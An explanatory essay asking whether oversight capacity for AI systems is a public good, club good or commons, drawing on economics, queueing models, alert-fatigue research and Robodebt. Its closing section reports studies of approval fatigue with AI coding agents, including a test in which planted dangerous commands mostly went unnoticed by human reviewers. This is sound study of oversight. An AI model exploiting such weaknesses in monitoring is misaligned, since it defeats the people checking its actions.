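# Is society's capacity to oversee AI-driven systems a public good, a club good or a commons?

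## What do rivalry and excludability mean, and what is oversight capacity?

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions about people, or rely on its output so heavily that it largely determines the result. An AI-driven system is a model, or an organisation's process, that makes or largely determines decisions like these. Oversight capacity is the ability to understand such a system and correct it. The organisations that run the systems have part of that ability, and regulators, courts, researchers, journalists and the people the decisions affect have the rest.

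Economists call the things people use "goods", whether or not anyone sells them. They usually sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep people out. This helps predict whether people will pay for a good voluntarily, whether it will run short, and who will go without. Oversight capacity is hard to sort this way because it includes things as different as a report and an official's working day.

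An imaginary public agency uses AI to decide claims for welfare benefits. It has published an outside audit of the system on its website, where thousands of people can read it. Claimants who think the system got their case wrong can go to the agency's appeals office, whose staff can examine 200 cases a month. One person reading the audit doesn't stop anyone else from reading it, but if 201 people appeal in a month, one of them has to wait.

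### The two tests and the four kinds of good

Rivalry means that one person's use of a good leaves less of it, or a worse version, for others. Excludability means that someone can, at an acceptable cost, keep others from using it. Treating each as a yes-or-no question, which is a simplification, gives four kinds of good. The everyday examples below come from *Ownership of individual-level health data, data sharing, and data governance*, an article on medical ethics.

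| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a pencil | Commons, or common-pool resource: berries in public woods |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a botanical garden for members | Public good: public security |

The owner of a pencil can refuse to lend it, and two people cannot write with it at once. A gate keeps non-members out of a garden, but each visitor can enjoy the plants without using them up. Anyone can walk into the woods, but a berry that one walker eats is gone for the others. Safe streets protect everybody who uses them, and one person walking home does not make them less safe for anyone else.

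Cole and McGinnis point out in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* that people can use "commons" in a general sense for anything shared, including public goods and club goods. In the narrower technical sense, a commons is a good that is rival and hard to exclude people from.

Economists developed the four kinds of good in stages. In 1954, Paul Samuelson defined a public good by rivalry alone, as one that everyone enjoys in common, with no one's consumption subtracting from anyone else's. If *X* is the total amount of a good and *xᵢ* is the amount that person *i* consumes, then for a private good *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*, because people divide the total. For a public good *xᵢ* = *X* for every person, because each consumes the whole. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, by the historian of economics Desmarais-Tremblay,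 traces the first definition using both rivalry and excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1969, and the first two-by-two table to a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave. Many accounts, including Cole and McGinnis's, instead credit Samuelson with both tests.

James Buchanan added the club good in a 1965 article, "An Economic Theory of Clubs". The usual example is a swimming pool that members pay for jointly and non-members cannot enter. Among other things, Buchanan analysed how many members such a club should have. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, used Buchanan's letters and papers to show that the idea grew out of a quarrel with Samuelson over whether governments must provide shared goods. Buchanan thought that people would often pay for such goods voluntarily if they could make suitable arrangements among themselves, and clubs were one such arrangement.

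The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom introduced the term "common-pool resources" for the last kind in 1977. A fishery is a clear example, because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others, and keeping boats out is costly or impossible. Elinor Ostrom later studied the rules communities use to stop such resources from running out, and received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009.

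### Matters of degree

The Ostroms also treated both properties as ranging from low to high, whereas Samuelson's scheme had only the two extremes. Their approach is more realistic because exclusion is rarely impossible. The Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Public Goods* (2001) defines a non-excludable good as one from which nobody can bar others "without excessive cost". For example, a guarded fence around the public woods would keep berry-pickers out, but it would cost far more than the berries are worth.

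Rivalry also comes in degrees. Even national defence, the textbook public good, protects some places better than others. In *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, written at the RAND Corporation, Minasian (1963) noted that shelters in Santa Monica do not protect people in Cambridge. Buchanan wrote more generally in a 1965 article that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness." In a later chapter, online as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, he called the pure definition highly restrictive and found criticism of it unsurprising.

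The most important case of partial rivalry is congestion, where rivalry appears only as use approaches capacity, in the form of delay or lower quality. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), a chapter of an introduction to Buchanan's work, uses a road as an example. On an empty road, one more driver doesn't affect the others, so the road behaves like a public good. Past some point, each new car slows everyone down. Eventually the road can get so full that no car can enter until another leaves.

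The appeals office behaves like the road. Its staff can handle 200 appeals a month with their usual care, so if 120 people appeal, one more appeal takes nothing from the others. If 260 people appeal every month and the staff keep to their usual care, 60 cases are left over each month, and after ten months the backlog is 600 cases, or three months' work. If the staff clear all 260 each month instead, each case gets about 77% of the usual time (200 divided by 260). The same shortage can therefore mean longer waits or worse hearings for claimants.

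Technology and law can both change whether a good is excludable. Samuelson gave the classic example in 1958, when American regulators were deciding whether to allow subscription television. A broadcast looks like a perfect public good because anyone with a set can tune in, but scrambling the signal and supplying descramblers only to those who pay makes it excludable. Samuelson denied that this turned the programme into an ordinary private good. One more family can watch at no extra cost, so excluding a family that would enjoy the programme wastes a benefit they could have had at no one's expense.

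Minasian, who quoted the passage, objected that the same reasoning would justify stations broadcasting nothing but a constant beep, so long as tuning in were free. The way people pay for television affects which programmes get made, and an argument that starts from an existing programme misses this. The passage and Minasian's objection both seem right, and both apply to the agency's audit. Once the audit exists, charging people to read it does harm and saves nothing, but that doesn't settle who will pay to produce a good one.

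Law works on excludability more directly. One statute could oblige the agency to publish its audit, and another could let the agency show it only to approved inspectors. The text would be identical and just as cheap to copy. It would be a public good under the first statute and a club good under the second. (Some economists reserve "club good" for things that eventually get crowded, which a document never does. Marciano's definition asks only for non-rivalry and excludability, and is simpler to work with.)

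Cases like this have led some scholars to doubt that goods have a fixed type. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2021), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, argue that a good's supposedly inherent nature depends on the institutions around it, so the standard taxonomy is an unreliable guide for policy. Cole and McGinnis, by contrast, say that Elinor Ostrom constantly reminded readers to distinguish a resource from the institution that manages it.

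Ostrom's separation is easy to apply to fish, because biology limits the catch whatever the law says. Oversight capacity has no such natural stock. People write the audits, train the reviewers and grant the legal powers, so Rayamajhee and Paniagua have the stronger argument on excludability. Rivalry depends less on such choices. A larger budget can raise the office's limit above 200, but no law can enable an officer to study two files at once. Ostrom's separation still helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that the appeals office is a public good because a public agency runs it.

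### Free-riding

When excluding people is hard, each of them has a reason to let others pay. In *Public Goods*, Cowen gives the example of a fireworks show that neighbours can watch from their windows. Each may value it at ten dollars, yet few will pay the organiser, and the show may never happen. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*, says this incentive arises when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, a person's own contribution probably costs more than it brings that person back, and one person's choice has little effect on what others do. Suppose that an independent audit costs €40,000 and would bring 5,000 claimants €20 each, or €100,000 in total. An equal share of the cost is €8, but if the benefit grows in step with the money raised, one claimant's €8 returns less than half a cent to that claimant. Asking people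 what the audit is worth to them does not solve the problem, because anyone who expects to pay according to the answer has, as Samuelson argued, a selfish interest in sending "false signals". Buchanan replied that this holds in large groups, but that people in small ones notice and adapt to each other's conduct and often cooperate. Cullity's entry also describes a second form of free-riding, in which people fail to show restraint, as with pollution, rather than fail to contribute. A claimant who files a hopeless appeal because the delay falls on other people is free-riding in this way.

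### Oversight and the capacity for it

The most usable definition of oversight comes from work on a narrower subject, AI companies that automate their own research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor as having oversight of that process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI outputs for errors. Oversight needs both, so a journalist who has mastered the agency's audit but cannot change any decision lacks it. An official who can overturn any decision but cannot tell which ones are wrong also lacks it, because the official's control is not informed.

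Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view from research on how people supervise machines. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when action is needed to reduce risk. They argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They reserve the term for deliberate human activity, which technology can support. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, allow that automated tools might one day oversee systems better or more cheaply than people.

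Oversight capacity, for Chan and colleagues, is the ability to achieve oversight. They mention expertise, human labour and monitoring tools as its ingredients. Gaube and colleagues add transparency about the system, enough time, and clear responsibilities. Put together, and applied to the benefits agency, the list comes to this:

- Information: the audit, the records of how the system reached each decision, and the claimant's file.
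- Skill: officers who know benefits law and enough about the system to recognise its typical mistakes.
- Reviewers' time: the hours that set the limit of 200 cases a month.
- Tools: for example, software that flags decisions out of line with similar cases.
- Authority to act: the legal power to overturn a decision or to make the agency change the system.

Chan and colleagues do not include authority in their examples, probably because a company already has power over its own research. Society cannot assume it has such power. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. An appeals office with ample staff and excellent software but no power to overturn decisions would be an example.

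The figure of 200 cases also covers only one kind of correction. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which changes individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which changes the system itself through retraining or redesign. The appeals office works case by case, after the decision. If its officers notice that the system keeps misreading seasonal workers' income, and the agency fixes the fault, a few dozen appeals may lead to thousands of corrected decisions.

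Chan and colleagues stress that organisations may forgo oversight they have the capacity to carry out, because of its cost or through negligence. They argue that what ultimately matters is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs (oversight demand) and the oversight it gets. Suppose that 500 of the agency's decisions in a month need review. The office could examine 200, but it examines 150 because managers have moved some officers to other work. The gap is 350 cases. Closing 300 of them would require more capacity. The office could already have examined the other 50, so a bigger office would be the wrong remedy for those.

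The 500 is the least certain number here, because how much review a process needs depends on how much delay and expense people will accept for fewer errors, and they disagree about that. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by tracking changes in demand without specifying its absolute level.

Capacity can also change, and AI can raise or lower it. In the research setting, Chan and colleagues expect that automating routine work could free people to review more, and that the extensive logs AI systems produce could make their work easier to audit than a person's. They also expect that people who no longer do the work by hand could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The agency could lose that knowledge too. Officers who learned the job by deciding claims themselves will retire, and their successors may never have decided one. The office could then catch fewer mistakes, even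 if it stayed fully staffed and still examined 200 cases a month.

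## Which parts of oversight capacity are rival, and which are excludable?

The benefits agency needs both its published audit and its appeals office to catch mistakes, but the two are different kinds of good, so it makes sense to test the parts of oversight capacity separately. Handling a case from start to finish involves six things to test: raw information about the system, the interpretation of that information, expert hours, institutional bandwidth (how many cases an institution can carry through in a given time), the right to act, and the resulting correction. Strictly speaking, the correction is a product of the capacity, not a part of it.

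### From raw information to correction

Like the published audit, raw information about what a system did, such as logs, case files and test results, is not rival. Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, reviewed the economics literature and found that economists disagree about whether information in general is excludable but agree that data is, because it always sits on hardware that somebody controls. The agency's logs are therefore a club good until it publishes them and others make copies, and a public good after that. Software for checking decisions is just as easy to copy, so the same classification applies.

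Interpretation means working out what the information shows, for instance that the system misreads irregular income. A written finding is as easy to share as the log it is based on. But an expert who explains a particular decision to a claimant is providing a service, and can't spend the same time helping someone else. Purtova and van Maanen similarly argue that consulting and education, which some economists class as rival information goods, are really services for providing information.

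Publishing information does not supply the people who can interpret it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about laws that require AI companies to disclose their training data. Checking whether a disclosure is true takes expertise that privacy and consumer-protection agencies mostly lack. Even American food regulators, who employ many scientists, find it too costly to verify a significant number of products.

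An hour of an expert's time is rival, and it is excludable because the expert's employer decides which file gets it, so it is a private good. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) calls individual attention clearly rival, as it can have only one focus at a time, but finds its excludability "more subtle". For example, an office manager can decide which cases the staff work on, but can't easily stop outsiders from sending messages that somebody has to read.

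Besides experts, institutions need hearing slots, clerks, lawyers and managers who sign things off to finish a case, and all of this bandwidth gets congested. Whether it is excludable depends on the rules for admitting cases. If the law requires the appeals office to take every appeal, its bandwidth is a commons. The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, selects its cases instead. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,600 appeals.

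A right to appeal is not rival, because giving it to one more claimant doesn't take it from anyone else, although each appeal uses some of the capacity to review decisions. Lawmakers can easily exclude people from the right by specifying who holds it, so it resembles a club good. The final say over a decision is rival, because two bodies can't both have it on the same claim.

A correction can overturn a single decision, which pays one claimant, or repair the model, which helps everyone whose claims it decides. The model's supplier may be able to withhold the repair from an agency that has stopped paying, but an agency that installs it can hardly limit it to some of its claimants. The repair can therefore be a club good among agencies and a public good among each agency's claimants.

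| Part | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw information | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Club good, then public good |
| Interpretation | Written findings no, personal advice yes | Findings until publication; advice always | Club or public good; advice is a private good |
| Expert hours | Yes | Yes, by the employer | Private good |
| Institutional bandwidth | Yes, near capacity | Only if the institution may refuse cases | Commons if it must take all cases; otherwise a club good that gets crowded |
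| Right to act | No, except for the final say | Yes, by law | Club good |
| Correction of one decision | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Correction of a shared model | No | Often between customers, hardly among the people it judges | Club or public good |

### What more information does to scarce hours

The rows of the table affect one another because non-rival information uses up rival attention. Herbert Simon described this in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Recipients also bear most of the cost of information, and Simon suggested to friends that they include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them.

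A simple model applies this to oversight. Call a report that correctly points to a mistake a valid flag. In any month,

corrections = the smaller of (valid flags) and (reviewer hours ÷ hours per case).

Suppose an appeals office has 2,000 reviewer hours a month and each case takes 10 hours, so it can handle 200 cases. If the number of valid flags doubles from 200 to 400, the office still handles only 200. If only 120 arrive, hiring more reviewers won't increase the number handled. The value of another flag or another reviewer therefore depends on which is in short supply.

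The model leaves out the time staff spend on surplus flags. Suppose staff read every flag, and that the 10 hours for each case include one hour to read the flag and nine to work on the case. Reading 400 flags takes 400 hours, and the remaining 1,600 are enough for about 178 cases. The office now corrects 22 fewer mistakes than before, even though every additional flag was right. Queues and tired reviewers can make the loss larger. Reading every flag may still be worthwhile if it lets staff pick out the most serious cases.

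But information can also save time. If each flag comes with a clear record of the data the system used and the rule it applied, a reviewer may need five hours per case instead of 10, so the same 2,000 hours would cover 400 cases. Simon thought that a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information, and that a new computer or department eases the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it produces. By that standard, software helps reviewers if it merges 200 alerts about one fault into a single case, but makes things worse if it sends them another 200 alerts.

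*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes a similar effect in its model of an economy where AI does more and more work and people's ability to check it becomes the bottleneck. In the model, checking gets cheaper as a platform's record of past disputes, audits and frauds grows, because the platform can match a new case to an old one without waiting to see how the new one ends. Such a record is non-rival, and it lets people check more work in each hour of their time, which is rival.

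Machines can do some of the checking as well. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, writes the share of work that gets checked as

φ = min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V*/(*κG*)}.

Here *m* is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, *V* is the human capacity available, *G* is the volume of work, and *κ* is the human capacity that each item needs. With *m* = 0, this is the flags-and-hours model written as a share. For example, 2,000 hours, at 10 hours a case, cover half of 400 cases. In Gan's own example, machines do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume of work doubles, the share falls to 40%. Volume stops affecting the share only when machines can do all the checking. The equation is theoretical and, as Gan points out, leaves out how many errors the unchecked work contains.

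How much of the checking machines can do depends on the material. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that automation gives the checker a lasting advantage in checking a claim against known facts, but helps the writer just as much as the checker when a text is screened for its rhetoric. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems that check other AI systems may share their blind spots and so give people false confidence.

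Spending fewer hours per case is an improvement only if the quality of review holds up. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. Over the same period, reviewers became less confident, and reviews became shorter after peaking in length in 2022. These changes don't show up in the number of reviews. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, but falling confidence is hard to interpret as a gain in efficiency.

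### How far a correction reaches

Two offices with the same staff can each handle 200 cases, but one can do much more good if it also gets the fault behind its cases repaired. If ten agencies rent the same model from one supplier, the repair can benefit claimants at all ten. The offices have equal capacity, but their corrections differ in reach, the number of decisions or people a correction affects. Chan and colleagues distinguish capacity from the oversight carried out, and reach adds a further measure of how many people that oversight helps.

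Reviewers' hours are scarce and rival, but they can produce a non-rival benefit. Reviewers need to fix a fault in a shared model only once, and the benefit to each user does not shrink as more people rely on the repair. A mistaken repair reaches just as many people, which is a reason to spend more hours on a change to a shared model than on a single appeal.

The Oversight Board does both kinds of work. It makes binding decisions on individual pieces of content, and it makes recommendations about Meta's rules (48 in 2024), which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days. One earlier recommendation led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing an educational exercise. In the three months from January 2025, more than 7.8 million people on Facebook and Instagram opened the notice offering this option, and nearly three million started the exercise, far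 more than the number of appeals the Board could have decided with any realistic increase in staff.

The Board's recommendations have a wider reach but give it less control, because Meta can decline them. The Board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already does 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. By August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 of the 317, about a third.

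In Australia's Robodebt scheme, corrections rarely reached people who had not asked for them. The scheme used an automated system, crude by the standards of AI, to recover welfare overpayments. It averaged people's income over time instead of using what they had earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including when they were out of work and rightly receiving benefits. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

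A tribunal could have ended the income averaging much earlier if its rulings had had wider effect. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported a royal commission's finding that the responsible department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in tribunal decisions and went on averaging incomes. An appeal would have made the cases public, but the government did not appeal. The tribunal had the information, expertise and time to see what was wrong. Its interpretation could have helped hundreds of thousands of people at no extra cost, but most of them had no way of reading it.

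Claimants could not be expected to fill the gap, because a person whose own debt is gone gains little by continuing to fight for strangers. This is the free-rider problem again. Carney concludes that reforms since then have restored adequate routes for individual grievances but neglected ways to prevent or respond to systemic harm.

### The case for a single label

Many writers nonetheless classify the whole subject as one type of good. Those who choose "public good" are mostly writing about AI safety, which is broader than oversight. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, described safe AI deployed for the benefit of humanity as a global public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) stated, "The safety of AI systems is a public good", and argued that each developer therefore has a reason to leave it to others to collect training data that makes models safer.

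*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) develops the argument furthest. It uses "AI safety" to mean measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI. The protection crosses borders, and one country can benefit from it without leaving less for another. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to free-ride on one another's investment in safety, which is the case for public funding and international coordination.

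This account is convincing for what good oversight achieves and for much of the knowledge behind it, but it fits the people and institutions less well, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge. They describe computing power, research funding and specialised talent as both rival and excludable, and say that the expertise and institutional capacity needed to apply good practice may be rival and, for a time, excludable. They also worry that if the public-good label makes safety everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states with the most power over it may escape some of theirs. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so there may be good reasons not to share it with everybody.

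The argument for calling such knowledge a club good is that companies can keep it to themselves, and often want to. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a payments company that can classify an odd transaction faster and more accurately than a newcomer because it has years of fraud cases to draw on. They expect that, without public intervention, records of rare failures will become a "proprietary moat", and other firms will repeat mistakes that one firm has already found. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *On closed door AI safety research*, one participant suggests that AI companies probably don't want to publish their work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) because it is also useful for building more capable systems. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about the companies' motives.

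Exclusion can encourage companies to keep better records. A company that can keep its failure records private, or charge for access, has a reason to compile them carefully, and records that are never made can't be shared. But exclusion also creates the waste that Samuelson saw in scrambled television, and it is worse here because the people shut out may go on to harm others. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund these records as public goods. The records are currently excludable, since a firm can keep them private for competitive advantage, so calling them public goods is a proposal to open them up.

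*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) gives the most detailed defence of the view that oversight capacity is a commons. It concerns a profession's whole pool of experts who know enough to check an AI system's output. Every employer in the field relies on that pool, and people enter it by doing junior work for years. An employer that replaces its juniors with AI keeps all the savings, but the eventual shortage of experts affects everyone. Nobody can stop that employer from hiring people whom others have trained. The damage stays hidden until the existing experts retire.

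Lovett presents this depletion as a falsifiable prediction. Gan's model contains the same delay, and Gan also looked for early signs in American employment data by testing whether employment had shifted away from entry-age workers. Gan found no effect, but the data did not cover hiring, where other researchers have found the change.

Salaries can also exclude employers from the pool of experts, as when a public agency can't match what a bank pays. But an employer can't easily keep the benefit of the training it pays for, since its trainees can leave for the bank. Lovett's argument that exclusion is difficult therefore fits training experts better than hiring them.

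Other writers use "commons" more loosely, to mean something shared. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* proposes "verification as a commons" for scientific publishing, in which research funders would contribute to the cost and poorer institutions would get fee waivers. This plan covers who should pay and who should have access, and it could apply to any of the four kinds of good.

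Purtova and van Maanen raise the main objection to all of these labels. They argue that data can be a club good and part of a larger common-pool resource at the same time, and that which description is useful depends on the purpose of the analysis. Treating data as a club good is useful if the aim is to get enough good data. Treating it as part of a commons is more useful if the data matters because it helps to sustain something else. The agency's logs also fit both descriptions. Someone deciding who should pay for keeping them can treat them as a club good, while someone worried about the backlog of appeals has to consider them together with the reviewers' time.

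They also argue that policies that treat data as an economic good can deliver more or better data, but not the other social goals that people attach to it. This warning applies directly to oversight. If a government classed oversight as a public good because information is one, and therefore required more disclosure, it could double the number of flags in an office that is short of staff hours.

The parts of oversight capacity are useless on their own, as supporters of a single label could point out. An appeals office, for example, is no use if it cannot overturn anything. This is why the model takes the smaller of two numbers instead of adding them. But the parts can still run short for different reasons. The agency can publish its audit once, at almost no cost, but it has to pay its reviewers every month. If it lacks the legal power to change the system, it cannot gain that power by publishing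 the audit or spending more on reviewers.

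## What happens when overseers receive more cases than they can examine?

When the appeals office receives too many cases, claimants either wait longer or get less of the staff's attention. Simple mathematics gives a good estimate of the delays, but the loss of attention has to be measured. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals, where software shows doctors and nurses thousands of warnings a year. Newer evidence comes from programmers who approve the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running commands on a computer.

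### Delay

The appeals office in the example can handle 200 cases a month, but queues form well below that limit. Several cases arrive on the same day, some take far longer than others, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday. Congestion would start only at case 201, as the example suggested, if cases arrived at regular intervals and all took equally long.

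The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of *λ* a day. The length of a review also varies at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution), and a reviewer who always has work finishes *μ* cases a day on average. Nobody gives up waiting, and *λ* is smaller than *μ*. The average time between a case's arrival and its decision is then

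*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

An additional case also delays other people's. If the arrival rate rises slightly, *W* rises by 1/(*μ* − *λ*)² for each unit of the increase, which is the slope of the formula above. That extra wait falls on all the *λ* cases that were already arriving each day. Multiplying the two gives the total delay that one more case imposes on the others:

*λ*/(*μ* − *λ*)².

For a reviewer who can finish 10 cases a day, the results are:

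| Cases arriving per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Total delay one more case imposes on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 0.4 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 2 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 38 days |

An average review takes a tenth of a working day, but when 9.5 cases arrive a day, one more case adds a combined 38 days to other people's waits. It delays everyone who arrives before the reviewer next clears the queue, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time can take a long time to do that.

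The last column measures how rival the reviewer's time is. It is close to non-rival at six cases a day and strongly rival at 9.5, although neither the law nor the staff has changed. A claimant deciding whether to appeal has a selfish reason to consider the two days, but not the other 38. This is free-riding through lack of restraint, and it is the usual argument for charging people to use something congested. The claimant may still be right to appeal, since a wrongly refused benefit may matter far more than 38 days of delay spread over many people.

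When the reviewer is this busy, small changes in capacity have large effects on waiting times. With 9.5 cases arriving a day, a reviewer who could finish 11 a day instead of 10 would cut the average time to a decision from two working days to about two-thirds of one. Idle hours keep the queue short, though they look like waste in a budget. A manager who keeps staff busy 95% of the time instead of 80% gets more decisions from them, but claimants wait four times as long.

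Once arrivals reach 10 a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing, as it did in the office that received 260 appeals a month. Real queues eventually stop growing because people give up, which shortens the queue without helping them, or because the office turns cases away. Taking urgent cases first shortens their wait and lengthens it for the rest. The average wait stays the same unless urgent cases tend to be quicker or slower to review. Reviewers can also spend less time on each case.

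### Attention

The largest body of evidence on hurried or inattentive review concerns alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as the warnings multiply or repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the electronic records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them 1,266,325 reminders, such as that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,203 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five and almost none of the drug warnings.

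The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations. People may be overloaded, with too many warnings and too little time to pick out the useful ones, or they may become desensitised, responding less to a warning as they get used to it. Overload calls for fewer useless warnings, while desensitisation calls for replacing old warnings or changing how they look.

The results on reminders fit the first explanation better. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, which are reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These are relative changes, so a 30% drop takes an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. The pattern for drug warnings was similar but weaker, partly because their acceptance rate was already so close to zero that it could hardly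 fall.

Suppose that the extra reminders caused the drop. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14% and the clinician acts on 0.56. The fourth reminder would then reduce the total number acted on, even if it was as useful as the other three. The network used 126 different reminders over the period. Whoever adds another can see the good it does but not the responses it takes away from the rest, and people overuse a commons for the same reason.

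The study can't establish that the reminders caused the drop, because it compared clinicians without varying what each of them saw. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons to set some aside. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, which is a rough correction. They also found that clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple theory of overload would not predict.

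Clinicians with heavier ordinary workloads, meaning more patients or appointments in a year, accepted reminders about as often as those with lighter ones. The researchers also found no desensitisation, but they could follow only six newly introduced reminders, too few to rule it out. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of the six, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

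Other research on the number of warnings is also divided. An influential earlier review, discussed by Ancker and colleagues, found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode. But hospitals differ in so many other ways that comparing them could easily miss an effect. The studies that changed the number of messages, or followed a change, did find an effect. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered people's odds of remembering the content by 41%.

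A doctor may override an alert out of fatigue, or because they know something the software doesn't, for instance that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. When clinicians in the New York study had dismissed a reminder once, they dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient. That could be habit, or their original reason could still have been good. Ancker and colleagues warn that many overrides are appropriate, so fewer overrides would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. With more than a million alerts, they could not check which overrides were appropriate.

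Interviews give a better idea of what people are doing when they dismiss a warning. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest. Others found alerts tiring because they did read them and had to work out what to do. Some alerts that doctors closed quickly had still been useful, because they prompted a moment's thought. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue is a matter of degree, and that future studies should ask clinicians about it as well as measure their behaviour.

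These accounts also make desensitisation harder to dismiss. Doctors said they read an alert properly at first but later relied on a rough memory of it, and one said that the extra care people take after a mistake wears off. Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a study of six reminders may have missed it.

AI-generated warnings seem to cause similar trouble. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. Of the factors they measured, alert fatigue was most strongly associated with a nurse's intention to override AI alerts. They asked about intentions at a single point in time, so the survey can't show what the nurses did on the ward or whether fatigue caused the intention to override. About 32% of the nurses tended to resist the AI's advice, while 27%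 tended to trust it too much, which is also a failure of oversight.

### Approving what AI agents do

A person supervising an AI agent can clear a request fastest by approving it, just as a doctor can usually clear a warning fastest by dismissing it. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software on a user's computer, and in their more cautious settings they ask permission before taking steps that might do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

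A high approval rate, like a high override rate, is weak evidence of fatigue. Most actions an agent proposes are harmless, so a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve most of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex doesn't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In their illustration of 10,000 actions by agents inside the company, 720 would have interrupted a user to ask for permission, and the automated reviewer refused seven of those. If it judged correctly, a person doing the same job would have had to read about 100 requests for each one worth refusing, which helps explain why people stop reading them.

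Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users do exercise judgement when requests are less frequent and concern something they care about. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they approve.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

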